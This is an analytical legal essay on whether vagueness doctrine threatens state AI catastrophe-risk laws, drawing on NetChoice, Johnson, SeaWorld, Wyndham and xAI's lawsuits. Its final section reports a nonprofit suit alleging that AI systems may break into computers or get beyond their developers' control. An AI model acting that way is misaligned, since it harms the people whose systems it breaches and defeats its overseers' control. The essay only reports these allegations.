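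The developer may also face the difficulty with "a child", because a single user among millions could carry out the attack. It would have to consider how all of them might behave and whether the most dangerous one might succeed.

#### Why "reason to know" did not help

A scienter requirement can make an unclear law fairer, because people who do not know the relevant facts are not guilty. California argued that the rules required a business to act only on what it already knew, and did not apply if it knew of no harm.

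The Ninth Circuit compared the rules with a federal drug law from an earlier case. That law punishes people who possess pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. Guilt depends on the facts defendants knew, and it is clear what they must have reason to believe. Under the California rules, a business had to have reason to know that something was "materially detrimental", a term the act did not explain. A business might know every relevant fact about its app and still not know whether the resulting distraction counted.

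Legislators therefore could not cure a vague release ban merely by limiting it to companies that knew, or should have known, that a risk was "unreasonable", because the meaning of that word would still be uncertain. But the drug law weakens the objection to making people estimate what strangers will do. People who sell pseudoephedrine may have to judge what a buyer intends, and the Ninth Circuit treated that law as an example of scienter working properly. A narrower AI law might similarly forbid a company to supply a model to someone it has reason to believe will use it to make a weapon.

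### How much of *NetChoice* applies to AI catastrophes

The judges in *NetChoice* began their discussion of vagueness by noting that courts must apply the doctrine rigorously to laws that involve speech. The rest of that discussion concerns unclear harms and inadequate notice. The judges did not say how much the stricter standard mattered, so the five rules might have failed without it.

To get the stricter standard, a developer would have to show that a release ban also restricts speech. It might argue that a model's answers are the developer's own speech, as xAI has argued about Grok. A ban on releasing a model because it can help someone build a weapon looks less like a restriction on speech than does a rule about what the model may say on a political subject.

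The judges' objections to undefined harm mostly do not apply to the AI statutes, because a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage is much easier to recognize than harm to a child's well-being. SB 1047 was more open to them because it defined some of its harms loosely. In the later laws, the uncertain part is the probability. For example, the word "material" in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is no clearer than it was in the children's act.

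The publication laws have a different weakness because they regulate what companies say about risk. In 2024 the same three judges blocked a part of the children's act that required businesses to report on the risks their data practices posed to children and plan to reduce them. The judges relied on the First Amendment, but also described having to give an opinion on "material detriment to children" as "vague and onerous". A developer could raise both objections to publishing its assessments of catastrophic risk. Its vagueness claim would be weaker than NetChoice's because the AI laws define the harm and excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

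Another rule in the children's act weakens the opponents' case. Businesses must estimate the ages of their young users "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of their data practices, or else give all users the protections meant for children. This duty depends on a judgment of risk, but the trial judge did not think NetChoice was likely to show that it was vague. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit considered only whether the rule violated free speech, and lifted the order blocking it. The option of protecting all users may make the duty easier to accept, because a business that is unsure of its estimates can still comply. Under a release ban, a company that is unsure about its model can be certain of complying only by not releasing it.

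### Objections to particular AI laws

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it considered the bill's standards and definitions vague, overbroad and sometimes impossible to meet. It also said the bill would make developers liable for failing to foresee and block every harmful use of a model, even by someone who had defeated its safeguards. The final bill did not go that far, because its ban covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. The Chamber was also addressing legislators, who could reject the bill without finding it unconstitutional.

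xAI took a vagueness claim to court. Its target was Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law about discrimination by AI systems that help to make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The penalty was $20,000 per violation. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, the company argued that the law violated free speech, equal protection and the limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, as well as being too vague.

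Much of xAI's vagueness claim concerned the meaning of discrimination. The law covered discrimination based on a person's "perceived" race, religion or other characteristics, and xAI asked whose perception counted. The law exempted widening an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," and xAI asked how far back in history one had to go and whether the exemption included discrimination against nineteenth-century Irish and Italian immigrants. These are good questions, but they would not arise under a law about deaths from biological weapons.

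Other parts of the claim come closer to AI catastrophe laws:

- **Care and foreseeability.** xAI objected that the law did not define "reasonable care" or "reasonably foreseeable". Similar words appeared in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act.
- **Likelihood.** Developers had to report discrimination to the attorney general if it was "reasonably likely" to have happened. xAI asked when it became likely enough.
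- **Evidence.** A "credible report" of discrimination also triggered this duty, and xAI asked whether one consumer's complaint would be enough.
- **Detail.** Developers had to provide "high-level summaries" of their training data, and xAI asked how high-level these had to be. A company writing a safety framework under SB 53 might similarly wonder how much detail to include.

xAI gave the first of these only a single sentence, and it is a weak objection. Courts have applied "reasonable care" in accident cases for generations, and in *Connally* Sutherland accepted words with a settled meaning in the common law. The question about likelihood is stronger, because it concerns how much probability is enough. But the law asked whether discrimination was likely to have occurred already, which a company could investigate, rather than whether an unprecedented disaster would occur in the future.

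The company also objected that Colorado's attorney general could both write the rules explaining the law and decide whom to sue. It warned that an attorney general could use such loose terms against political opponents. This is the arbitrary-enforcement argument from *Papachristou*, applied to a business. But rules can also make a law clearer, and a company that follows a published rule has a good defense if an official later reads the law differently.

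The vagueness claim relies heavily on decisions about speech and includes the argument that laws touching on speech must be especially precise. It does not cite *Johnson*. A challenge to a release ban would need more than this complaint contains, particularly on how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

#### What happened to the Colorado law

SB 24-205 already had little support among the officials responsible for it. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, and Attorney General Philip Weiser, the defendant in xAI's suit, had called it "really problematic". Legislators had postponed it until June 30, 2026, without fixing it.

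The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side about two weeks after the company sued. It argued that the law violated equal protection, and it left the vagueness claim to xAI, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. All three parties then asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might soon change the law. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. Colorado could not investigate or penalize violations until at least two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

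Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the new law, businesses must keep records and tell consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, along with the old law's main requirement that developers foresee and guard against a risk.

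The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted the case as the first win for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. The win was political, because legislators replaced the law before a judge decided whether any of it was vague. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was still continuing in October 2026, when the attorney general was preparing rules for the new law.

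## The case that AI risk duties would survive

Defenders of AI risk duties would probably cite *Nash v. United States* (1913) first. Justice Holmes wrote that opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court a year before he ruled for International Harvester. Prosecutors had charged a group of turpentine and rosin traders under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, with conspiring to restrain and monopolize trade. They accused the traders of pushing down the market price, spreading false reports about supplies, trying to bribe competitors' employees and selling below cost to ruin rivals. The Court had recently read the Act to forbid only undue restraints of trade. The traders argued that this reading made the Act too vague to enforce as a criminal law, because they could not know in advance which restraints a jury would consider undue.

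Holmes found no constitutional difficulty. He wrote that many legal rules make a person's fate depend on "estimating rightly" a question of degree, which means reaching the same estimate as the jury later does. In homicide, for example, the same fatal act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous it was in the circumstances the person knew about, so someone who misjudges the danger may face the death penalty. The Court reversed the traders' convictions because of the trial judge's jury instructions, but it left the Act in force.

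The homicide example is closer to AI catastrophe than the turpentine trade is, because guilt depends on an estimate of danger. But Holmes expected people to judge danger by common experience. Everyone knows roughly what may happen if someone fires a gun into a crowd, while hardly anyone has comparable experience of releasing a powerful AI model.

Judges still rely on *Nash v. United States*. The legal database Go Syfert lists 1,906 citations to it by 145 courts, including one by a federal court in Tennessee in 2025.

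### Criminal laws that already depend on risk

If requiring an estimate of risk made a law void, much of American criminal law would be void. Verrilli, Caldwell and colleagues argued this for the Government in *Johnson*. Their *Supplemental Brief for the United States* lists more than 200 state statutes that punish conduct that puts others at risk of injury, including laws on reckless endangerment, child abuse, arson, kidnapping, vehicular homicide and resisting arrest. One of its California examples makes it a crime to pollute the air in a way that creates an "unreasonable risk" of death or great bodily injury. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the same phrase about AI models.

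The lawyers conceded that one person might call a 10 percent chance of injury a "serious risk" while another would say 1 percent was enough. But they argued that criminal law has always tolerated such disagreement. Jurors, for example, may differ about how sure they must be to convict "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody thinks that makes every criminal trial unconstitutional.

They also contrasted risk with the standards in older vagueness cases. Whether behavior is "annoying" depends on who is annoyed, but whether it might hurt somebody is a factual question, even if a hard one. This contrast works better for "risk" than for "unreasonable", since the Court had struck down the ban on "unreasonable" grocery prices. A defender of the AI bans could answer that negligence law has given "unreasonable risk" a meaning that "unreasonable price" never had. Jurors in accident cases ask whether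 a careful person would have run the risk, considering how likely and how bad the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to avoid.

The Government lost *Johnson*, and two of the federal laws on its list were later struck down at least in part. Verrilli and colleagues had pointed out that section 16 of the criminal code, which the Court partly struck down in *Dimaya*, was open to the same main objection as the residual clause. But that objection was to requiring courts to imagine an ordinary crime, and almost all the other laws on the list concern real-world conduct.

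Many of the listed laws have a safeguard that the AI release bans lacked. New York's endangerment law, for example, punishes only people who act "recklessly", which generally means they knew about a serious risk and ignored it. A ban limited to companies that consciously disregarded a danger would be much closer to the laws on the list.

### Dangerous workplaces

Employers have had a very broad duty to prevent harm since 1970. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are killing or badly injuring employees or are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". A House committee explained that the clause would protect people whose work was so unusual that no safety standard yet covered it.

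To prove a violation, the Labor Department must show that:

1. something in the workplace was a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or actually did; and
4. the employer had a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or greatly reduce it.

Courts have rejected claims that the clause is void on its face. They have addressed concerns about fair notice by reading it narrowly, to cover only preventable hazards, or only precautions that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known to take.

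The appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the clause to an unusual workplace in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014). On February 24, 2010, Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, lay on a platform just below the surface of a pool during a show. A killer whale named Tilikum had learned to copy her by rolling over, but this time he pulled her into the pool and would not let go, and she drowned.

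The Labor Department proposed a $70,000 fine for a willful violation. An administrative judge found the violation serious but not willful, reduced the fine to $7,000, and required SeaWorld to use barriers, distance or something equally safe to protect its trainers during shows.

SeaWorld argued that no recognized hazard remained because its training methods controlled the danger. No federal standard mentioned killer whales, and SeaWorld also claimed the clause was vague as applied because nobody had warned the company that the government would require barriers or distance.

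Judge Judith Rogers, writing for two of the three judges, rejected both arguments. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and SeaWorld did not let its own trainers swim with him. The company's incident reports described other whales biting trainers, lunging at them and pulling them into the water. In 2006, one whale repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater over about 10 minutes. SeaWorld had temporarily kept trainers away from its whales after some of these incidents, so Rogers thought it could have foreseen that the government would require the same precautions.

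SeaWorld also pointed out that California inspectors had not cited its San Diego park after a whale broke a trainer's foot. But the inspectors had warned in their report that nobody could guarantee the trainers' safety in the water.

Nobody in the case had to calculate the chance that a whale would attack during a given show. The administrative judge set aside SeaWorld's figures on how predictably its whales behaved because the figures were not rigorous, and treated Brancheau's death as proof that close contact was likely to kill. An employer can therefore violate the general duty clause even if experts have no agreed way to measure the risk.

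Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, dissented. He listed dangerous entertainments, including football, bull riding and stock car racing, whose participants know the risks and want to take part, and asked who should decide that a risk is too high for them. Rogers replied that Congress had already given that decision to the Labor Department. Kavanaugh's objection would have less force against an AI law, since the people whom a biological attack might kill have not agreed to the risk.

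#### Hazards that nobody can prevent

Two earlier workplace rulings, both of which Rogers distinguished, show possible limits on such a duty. In one, the Labor Department cited Pelron, a company that mixed ethylene oxide into its products, and defined the hazard as the "possibility" that some of the chemical would remain unreacted and build up. The commission that reviews these citations found that nobody could rule out that possibility, so Pelron could have complied only by closing its plant. An AI law that forbade any possibility of catastrophic misuse would have the same fault, which the release bans avoided by covering only unreasonable risks.

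In the other ruling, an administrative judge sided with a company that managed apartment buildings where residents might attack its staff, because the company could not prevent crimes by other people. AI developers might say the same about terrorists. But a developer usually has more control than a property manager, because it can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch how customers use it, or decline to release it. It loses much of that control if it lets people download the model and run it on their own computers.

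#### Chemical disasters

The Clean Air Act also has a general duty for accidents that could kill people well beyond the workplace. Under section 112(r)(1), which Congress added in 1990, companies that handle extremely hazardous substances must identify the hazards of an accidental release, run a safe facility and limit the damage if a release occurs. They must identify the hazards with "appropriate hazard assessment techniques", but the section does not specify which ones, so companies must choose how to estimate the risk, as they would under an AI release ban.

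Congress made the duty apply "in the same manner and to the same extent" as the workplace clause, so a court considering a vagueness challenge to it would have good reason to follow cases such as *SeaWorld*. Rare chemical disasters also resemble AI catastrophes more closely than whale attacks do, but chemical engineers know how poisonous their substances are and have many past leaks and explosions to study.

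### The hotel company and the hackers

Hackers broke into the computer network of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, the hackers stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC sued Wyndham for failing to protect the data. Federal law prohibits "unfair" business practices, and the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it.

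In *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), Wyndham complained that nobody had told it which security measures it needed. The Third Circuit answered that the statute requires a cost-benefit analysis. A company has to consider how likely and how severe the harm to its customers would be at a given level of security, and what better security would cost those customers. The court admitted that this standard was "far from precise" and that some cases would be borderline. It quoted Holmes's sentence from *Nash* and held that due process does not entitle a company to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls". Wyndham had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

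FTC v. Wyndham is the most useful of the business cases for defenders of AI risk duties, because the company had to judge what unknown criminals might do. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The judges could think of no authority for that principle and pointed to the ordinary rule that people can be liable for a foreseeable crime if their own carelessness made it easier. An AI developer that released a model with weak safeguards could expect the same answer if it made Wyndham's argument.

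Wyndham also warned that the FTC would soon sue supermarkets that were "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". The judges replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped should hardly be immune from liability.

Congress left the word "unfair" in the statute vague on purpose. When it wrote the original law in 1914, a Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices but decided against it because there were too many to define, and businesses could invent new ones even if the law named 20. Legislators who worry about AI could say the same about the ways people might misuse a model.

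*Wyndham* still does not show that a release ban would be valid. The company argued mainly that the FTC had not explained its interpretation of the statute, and the judges thought it unwise to strike down a century-old law when nobody had squarely asked them to. They also required less notice because the statute was civil and regulated business. They ruled before any trial, on the FTC's version of the facts, which was damning because it described protections that were missing rather than weak. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep the factory-set passwords.

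Wyndham had also received plenty of warning. In 2007 the FTC published a guidebook that advised businesses to use firewalls, encryption and strong passwords. Before the first attack, the agency had brought four or five complaints against other companies over similar failings, one of which closely matched the case against Wyndham. The judges wrote that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" to the company that a court might rule against it.

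### Hazards that a new industry can recognize

SeaWorld could learn from its own incident reports, and Wyndham from earlier hacks. An AI developer deciding whether a model might help someone start an epidemic has no earlier case to learn from, and the industry is too young to have many settled customs. Opponents of AI risk duties can therefore accept these precedents and still argue that a careful developer would have to guess.

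Defenders can reply that an industry may recognize a hazard before it has killed many people. Much of the evidence against SeaWorld concerned incidents that did little harm, such as bites that usually did not break the skin. An AI company's tests can give the same kind of warning. If its own staff record that a model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the company will struggle to claim later that it had no notice. The frameworks that large developers must publish under California's SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts will add to this evidence.

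A law that relied only on what each company knew would reward companies for not testing. The workplace clause partly avoids this, because a hazard counts if the industry recognizes it, even if the employer does not. A developer that skipped a test its competitors considered essential would therefore gain little from its ignorance.

Regulators can help by publishing advice, as the FTC did, and they need not wait for perfect definitions. Justia's summary of another D.C. Circuit case, *Nat'l Oilseed Processors Assoc. v. OSHA* (2014), says grain businesses challenged a federal rule on hazardous materials, arguing partly that the term "combustible dust" was too vague. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had issued only an interim definition while it worked on a precise one. The court held that the term was clear enough to give fair warning, and noted that the agency had offered further guidance.

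The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would be much easier for a court to find out whether a company had removed the data than to estimate the chance of an attack. But one group's recommendation is not yet an industry custom, and a developer might reasonably prefer a different safeguard.

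Recognizing a hazard is also easier than estimating it. A developer may know that its model could help a terrorist without knowing whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. *SeaWorld* and *Wyndham* did not depend on such an estimate. SeaWorld was already using the precautions the government wanted, at least with Tilikum, and did not argue that they would hurt its profits. In *Wyndham*, no sensible estimate of the risk of hacking could have justified leaving factory-set passwords in place.

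These cases would therefore help a state much more against a developer that ignored a cheap and familiar precaution than against one that had taken every precaution it knew of and had to decide whether the remaining risk was low enough for release. A state could ask the court to uphold the law and let careful companies challenge it later as applied to them, but that argument was safer before *Johnson* made facial challenges easier.

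### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The AI company xAI has already taken a vagueness claim to a federal judge and lost, at least for now. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build their systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether copyright protects any of it, and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

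On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims, which concerned trade secrets, free speech and vagueness. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of his reasoning.

Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not a model of clarity by itself, but the law followed it with a precise list of topics. xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, so a company could never be sure it had disclosed enough. Bernal answered that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors, and that an incomplete list is better than none. xAI also said it did not know what "dataset" meant, but it had used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

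Other questions required more evidence. xAI saw a discrepancy between the law's references to "training" data and to "development" data, and Bernal wanted to know how the industry used those terms and what legislators had intended. xAI also asked whether developers had to report on systems they had licensed. Bernal declined to answer because xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself and had not said that it had any such systems. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he criticized the company for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He left open the possibility that better evidence would change the result.

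This ruling helps the publication laws somewhat. Like AB 2013, they list the subjects that a company must address, and a developer that challenged one as applied to itself would need to show a real difficulty in its own work. About five weeks later, xAI still complained in its suit against Colorado that "high-level summaries" was too vague. The ruling's help is limited because AB 2013 requires no estimate of risk. A developer has to describe data it has already used, and it can look up most of the answers. Bernal therefore had no reason to consider how a company should judge the chance of a catastrophe, or how much risk is too much.

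xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17 in case No. 26-1591. California filed its brief in July, arguing that the law regulates only commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than other speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). On November 18 xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. The appeals judges will have a precedent that Bernal lacked, because the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice* eight days after his order.

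## Whether a forecast about one AI model concerns something real or imagined

When a company releases an AI model, the model and the decision to release it are real, but a later attack using the model may never happen. Opponents of AI risk duties can therefore compare a forecast of catastrophe to the imagined crimes in *Johnson*, while defenders can compare it to the familiar question of whether someone drove dangerously.

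In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected that the residual clause tied the estimate of risk to an imagined ordinary case, "not to real-world facts or statutory elements." The Court did not define "real-world" facts, and did not need to, because the typical witness tamperer was clearly hypothetical. At least three definitions fit the opinion, and a decision to release an AI model meets some of them better than others.

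### What "real-world" might mean

The easiest definition of "real" to meet is that the risk comes from an identified act. Scalia distinguished most other risk laws because they concern what one defendant did on one occasion. A court judging a release could name the company, the model version, its safeguards and the date, without having to imagine a typical developer.

But a law can be too vague even when it applies to an identified act. International Harvester sold real machines at real prices, and Kentucky's law was still void because the company had to compare those prices with prices in an imaginary market.

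A stricter definition would also require the estimate to rest on facts that the defendant knew or could have found out. A developer knows how its model scored in tests, which requests it refuses and whether testers got around the safeguards, but not who will try to misuse it. Drivers also do not know whether a child is about to run into the road, and nobody calls that danger imaginary. Unlike developers, though, drivers have a fair idea of how often children do this.

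The hardest definition for a release to meet requires that a court have evidence for choosing between competing estimates. Under the residual clause, judges had no reliable way to choose between two accounts of how an attempted burglary usually ends. Experts could similarly disagree about who would misuse an AI model. One might picture a lone student who gives up after a failed experiment, and another a trained team with money and a laboratory. Test results would show what help the model could give each of them, but not which to expect.

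*Dimaya* gives defenders some support, because the Court struck down the clause even though it excluded nearly everything that might happen after the crime. That suggests the imagined crime was a bigger problem than the imagined aftermath, and with an AI release only the aftermath is imagined.

Opponents can answer with another passage in *Johnson*, where Scalia asked of injuries remote from the crime itself, "how remote is too remote?" A developer could ask the same about an attack two years after a model's release by someone who combined its advice with a textbook and a stolen sample. None of the Court's three decisions involved a real act that was dangerous only because of what strangers might do afterward, so the Court has not settled the question.

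### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

Many laws already require judges and juries to consider harm that did not happen. The most common is reckless endangerment. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on for their criminal laws, applies it to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury." The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

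Suppose a man fires a rifle down a busy street and misses everyone. To convict him, a jury must decide how likely he was to hit somebody, even though everyone now knows he didn't. An estimate of a harm that never occurred can therefore still be about real-world conduct. Otherwise, a state could punish dangerous behavior only after somebody got hurt.

Courts require the danger to be real. In Pennsylvania, pointing an unloaded gun at someone is generally not reckless endangerment, because the gun cannot fire. A developer can test whether a model poses a real danger in a similar sense, since one that gives useless advice about viruses is like an unloaded gun. But a man who points a rifle down the street has already aimed it himself, whereas a developer whose model gives good advice has supplied something more like a loaded gun to a very large number of people, almost none of whom will ever want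 to fire it.

Federal waste law goes further, because courts can act on danger that comes from a situation rather than one reckless moment. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the government or a private citizen can sue a company whose waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment." The judge can order the company to stop or to clean up the waste. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, although the harm may come later.

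A federal appeals court applied this provision in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006). Mallinckrodt had once owned a chemical plant that released mercury into the Penobscot River, and it argued for a stricter test of how near and how serious the harm had to be. The court held that a reasonable prospect of serious harm was enough if the threat was near-term, and it did not require anyone to put a number on the chance that someone would fall ill. It upheld an order that made the company pay for a scientific study of the river.

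The mercury case is a good precedent for treating a future harm as real, and its order for a study would suit an AI dispute in which nobody yet knows the risk. The analogy is weaker in other ways. Mercury harms people through chemistry and diet, which scientists can study in the river itself, while an AI model usually causes harm only when a person misuses it. The waste provision also leads first to a court order, so a company learns exactly what it must do before anyone can punish it for not doing it. A developer under a release ban could owe a penalty for a guess it had already made.

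#### A Canadian case about a birth

In *R v Levkovic* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a crime that depended on an unobservable likelihood. After Ivana Levkovic moved out of an apartment, the superintendent found a baby's remains in a bag on the balcony. Levkovic told police that she had fallen and given birth alone. The remains had decomposed too far for a pathologist to tell whether the baby had been born alive.

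Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to dispose of a child's body to conceal the birth, "whether the child died before, during or after birth." Levkovic, who was charged under this law, argued that the word "before" made it too vague because a woman could not tell when in pregnancy a fetus became a "child". The trial judge agreed and removed the word, but an appeals court restored it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Morris Fish read it to cover a child who died before birth only if the child would likely have been born alive. He concluded that this gave fair warning to a woman who hid the remains of a baby at or near full term.

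Under this reading, a court must estimate the chance of a live birth that did not take place. The estimate concerns one pregnancy and one set of remains, just as a court judging an AI release would estimate the risk from one model. The Canadian judges did not consider such an estimate too speculative for criminal law.

The case helps defenders less than it first seems to. Doctors know from a vast number of births how survival depends on the length of a pregnancy, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Canadian courts also use a more forgiving test, under which a law is clear enough if it provides an adequate basis for legal debate. "Likely" is also easier to apply than "unreasonable", but a legislature that banned only releases likely to cause a catastrophe would ban almost nothing, because even an alarming risk, such as a 3 percent chance of mass death, is far from likely.

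### One model under five wordings

The wording of an AI law affects how much a court would have to forecast. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at biology. The developer estimates a 0.2 percent chance per year that someone will use the model in an attack that kills 50 people. Outside reviewers study the same tests and give estimates from 0.01 percent to 3 percent, a 300-fold range. These figures are invented.

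#### "Unreasonable risk"

A release ban like California's or New York's would leave both measurement uncertainty and threshold uncertainty. A court could reduce the second by borrowing the cost-benefit reasoning of negligence law. Multiplying each probability by 50 deaths gives an expected toll per year:

- 0.005 deaths on the lowest estimate;
- 0.1 deaths on the developer's estimate; and
- 1.5 deaths on the highest estimate.

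If the court valued a life at $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $50,000, $1 million or $15 million a year, depending on the estimate. Suppose a safeguard that removed the risk entirely would cost $2 million a year. The developer could reasonably do without it on its own estimate, but not on the highest one. Even if everyone agreed on what "unreasonable" means, the court would still have to choose an estimate to decide the case.

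This wording covers every kind of danger, including ones legislators have not thought of. But a state might find a violation very hard to prove, and a court might strike the law down.

#### The risk of models of this type in ordinary use

A legislature might instead ban any model "of a type that poses an unreasonable risk in ordinary use". The court would then have to choose a type and judge its risk, rather than the risk of the developer's own model. Suppose the average risk is 0.01 percent for all models of that size and 1 percent for models that can guide laboratory work, and the developer's model belongs to both groups. The court would also have to imagine ordinary use, but ordinary users ask for help with email and homework, while the danger comes from a few atypical users.

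This wording leaves both uncertainties in place and brings back the imagined ordinary case, much as "by its nature" did in *Davis*. It also protects people less. A developer that removed all its safeguards might escape liability because models of that type are usually safe, while a careful developer might be liable because others were careless.

#### A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year

A numerical ceiling removes threshold uncertainty. The developer's estimate of 0.2 percent is twice the limit, so by its own account it may not release the model. But the court still has to decide whom to believe, because the estimates range from a tenth of the limit to 30 times the limit. The ceiling also makes small differences more important. Hardly anyone would care whether the chance was 0.09 or 0.11 percent under a ban on unreasonable risk, but under the ceiling only 0.09 is lawful, which gives a developer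 a strong reason to arrive at that figure.

The ceiling would also let risks add up across models. If companies released 20 models, each with an independent 0.09 percent chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 1.8 percent. A company below the ceiling would not have to take even a very cheap precaution.

#### A measured capability trigger

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model if untrained volunteers, with its help, complete at least 60 percent of the steps in a specified laboratory exercise. The volunteers complete 45 percent, so the developer may release the model. The law does not depend on the chance of an attack, so the reviewers need not agree on it.

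This kind of trigger removes both uncertainties if the law or a regulation specifies the exercise, the volunteers' training, the time allowed and the passing score. A looser trigger, such as being "capable of materially assisting" an attacker, would leave a court to decide how to measure the assistance and how much counts as material.

The trigger does not protect against anything the test does not measure. The reviewer who estimated 3 percent may be right, perhaps because skilled attackers would gain more than beginners, but the release would still be lawful. The law would forbid the release of a model that exceeded the score, even if its safeguards made it safe. The test would also need regular revision as models and laboratory methods changed.

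#### The developer's own published limit

Under the publication laws, the developer chooses its own limit. Suppose it has promised not to release any model for which its safety team estimates a yearly risk above 0.5 percent. If the team estimates 0.2 percent, the developer can release the model without breaking that promise. A court would have to find out what the team concluded and whether the conclusion was honest, but would not have to calculate the risk.

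Such a promise removes threshold uncertainty and, because it specifies whose estimate counts, most of the measurement uncertainty. A loosely worded promise would remove neither. But the public gets only as much protection as the developer offers. A more cautious developer that had promised to stay below 0.1 percent would break the law by releasing an identical model with the same estimate, so developers have a reason to promise little.

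| Wording | Uncertainty removed | Result on the invented figures | Main cost in protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable risk" | Neither | Depends on the estimate and on what is reasonable | None on paper, but violations are hard to prove |
| Models of this type in ordinary use | Neither | Depends on the type chosen | Ignores an unusually careless release |
| Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year | Threshold | Unlawful on the developer's estimate, lawful on the lowest | Permits every risk below the ceiling |
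| Measured capability trigger | Both, if the law fixes the test | Lawful, with a score of 45 percent against a limit of 60 | Misses dangers outside the test |
| Developer's published limit | Both, if the promise is specific | Lawful, at 0.2 percent against a limit of 0.5 | Developer decides how much risk to allow |

Only the wording about types of model replaces the real model with an imagined one. A challenge to a ban on "unreasonable risk" or to the numerical ceiling would have to rely more on the other objection in *Johnson*, that judges had no reliable way to measure the risk.

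### The suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofits have asked a court to act on a forecast of AI catastrophe under an existing statute. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger.

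The nonprofits object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems whose risks are catastrophic;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers; and
- deploying systems that may get beyond their developers' control.

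A court could decide whether a system had hacked someone's computer by looking at what happened. Testers can at least try to determine whether a system can escape control, since that depends on its capabilities. Only the practice of deploying systems that "pose catastrophic risks" directly requires a forecast, and it has the same two uncertainties as a release ban.

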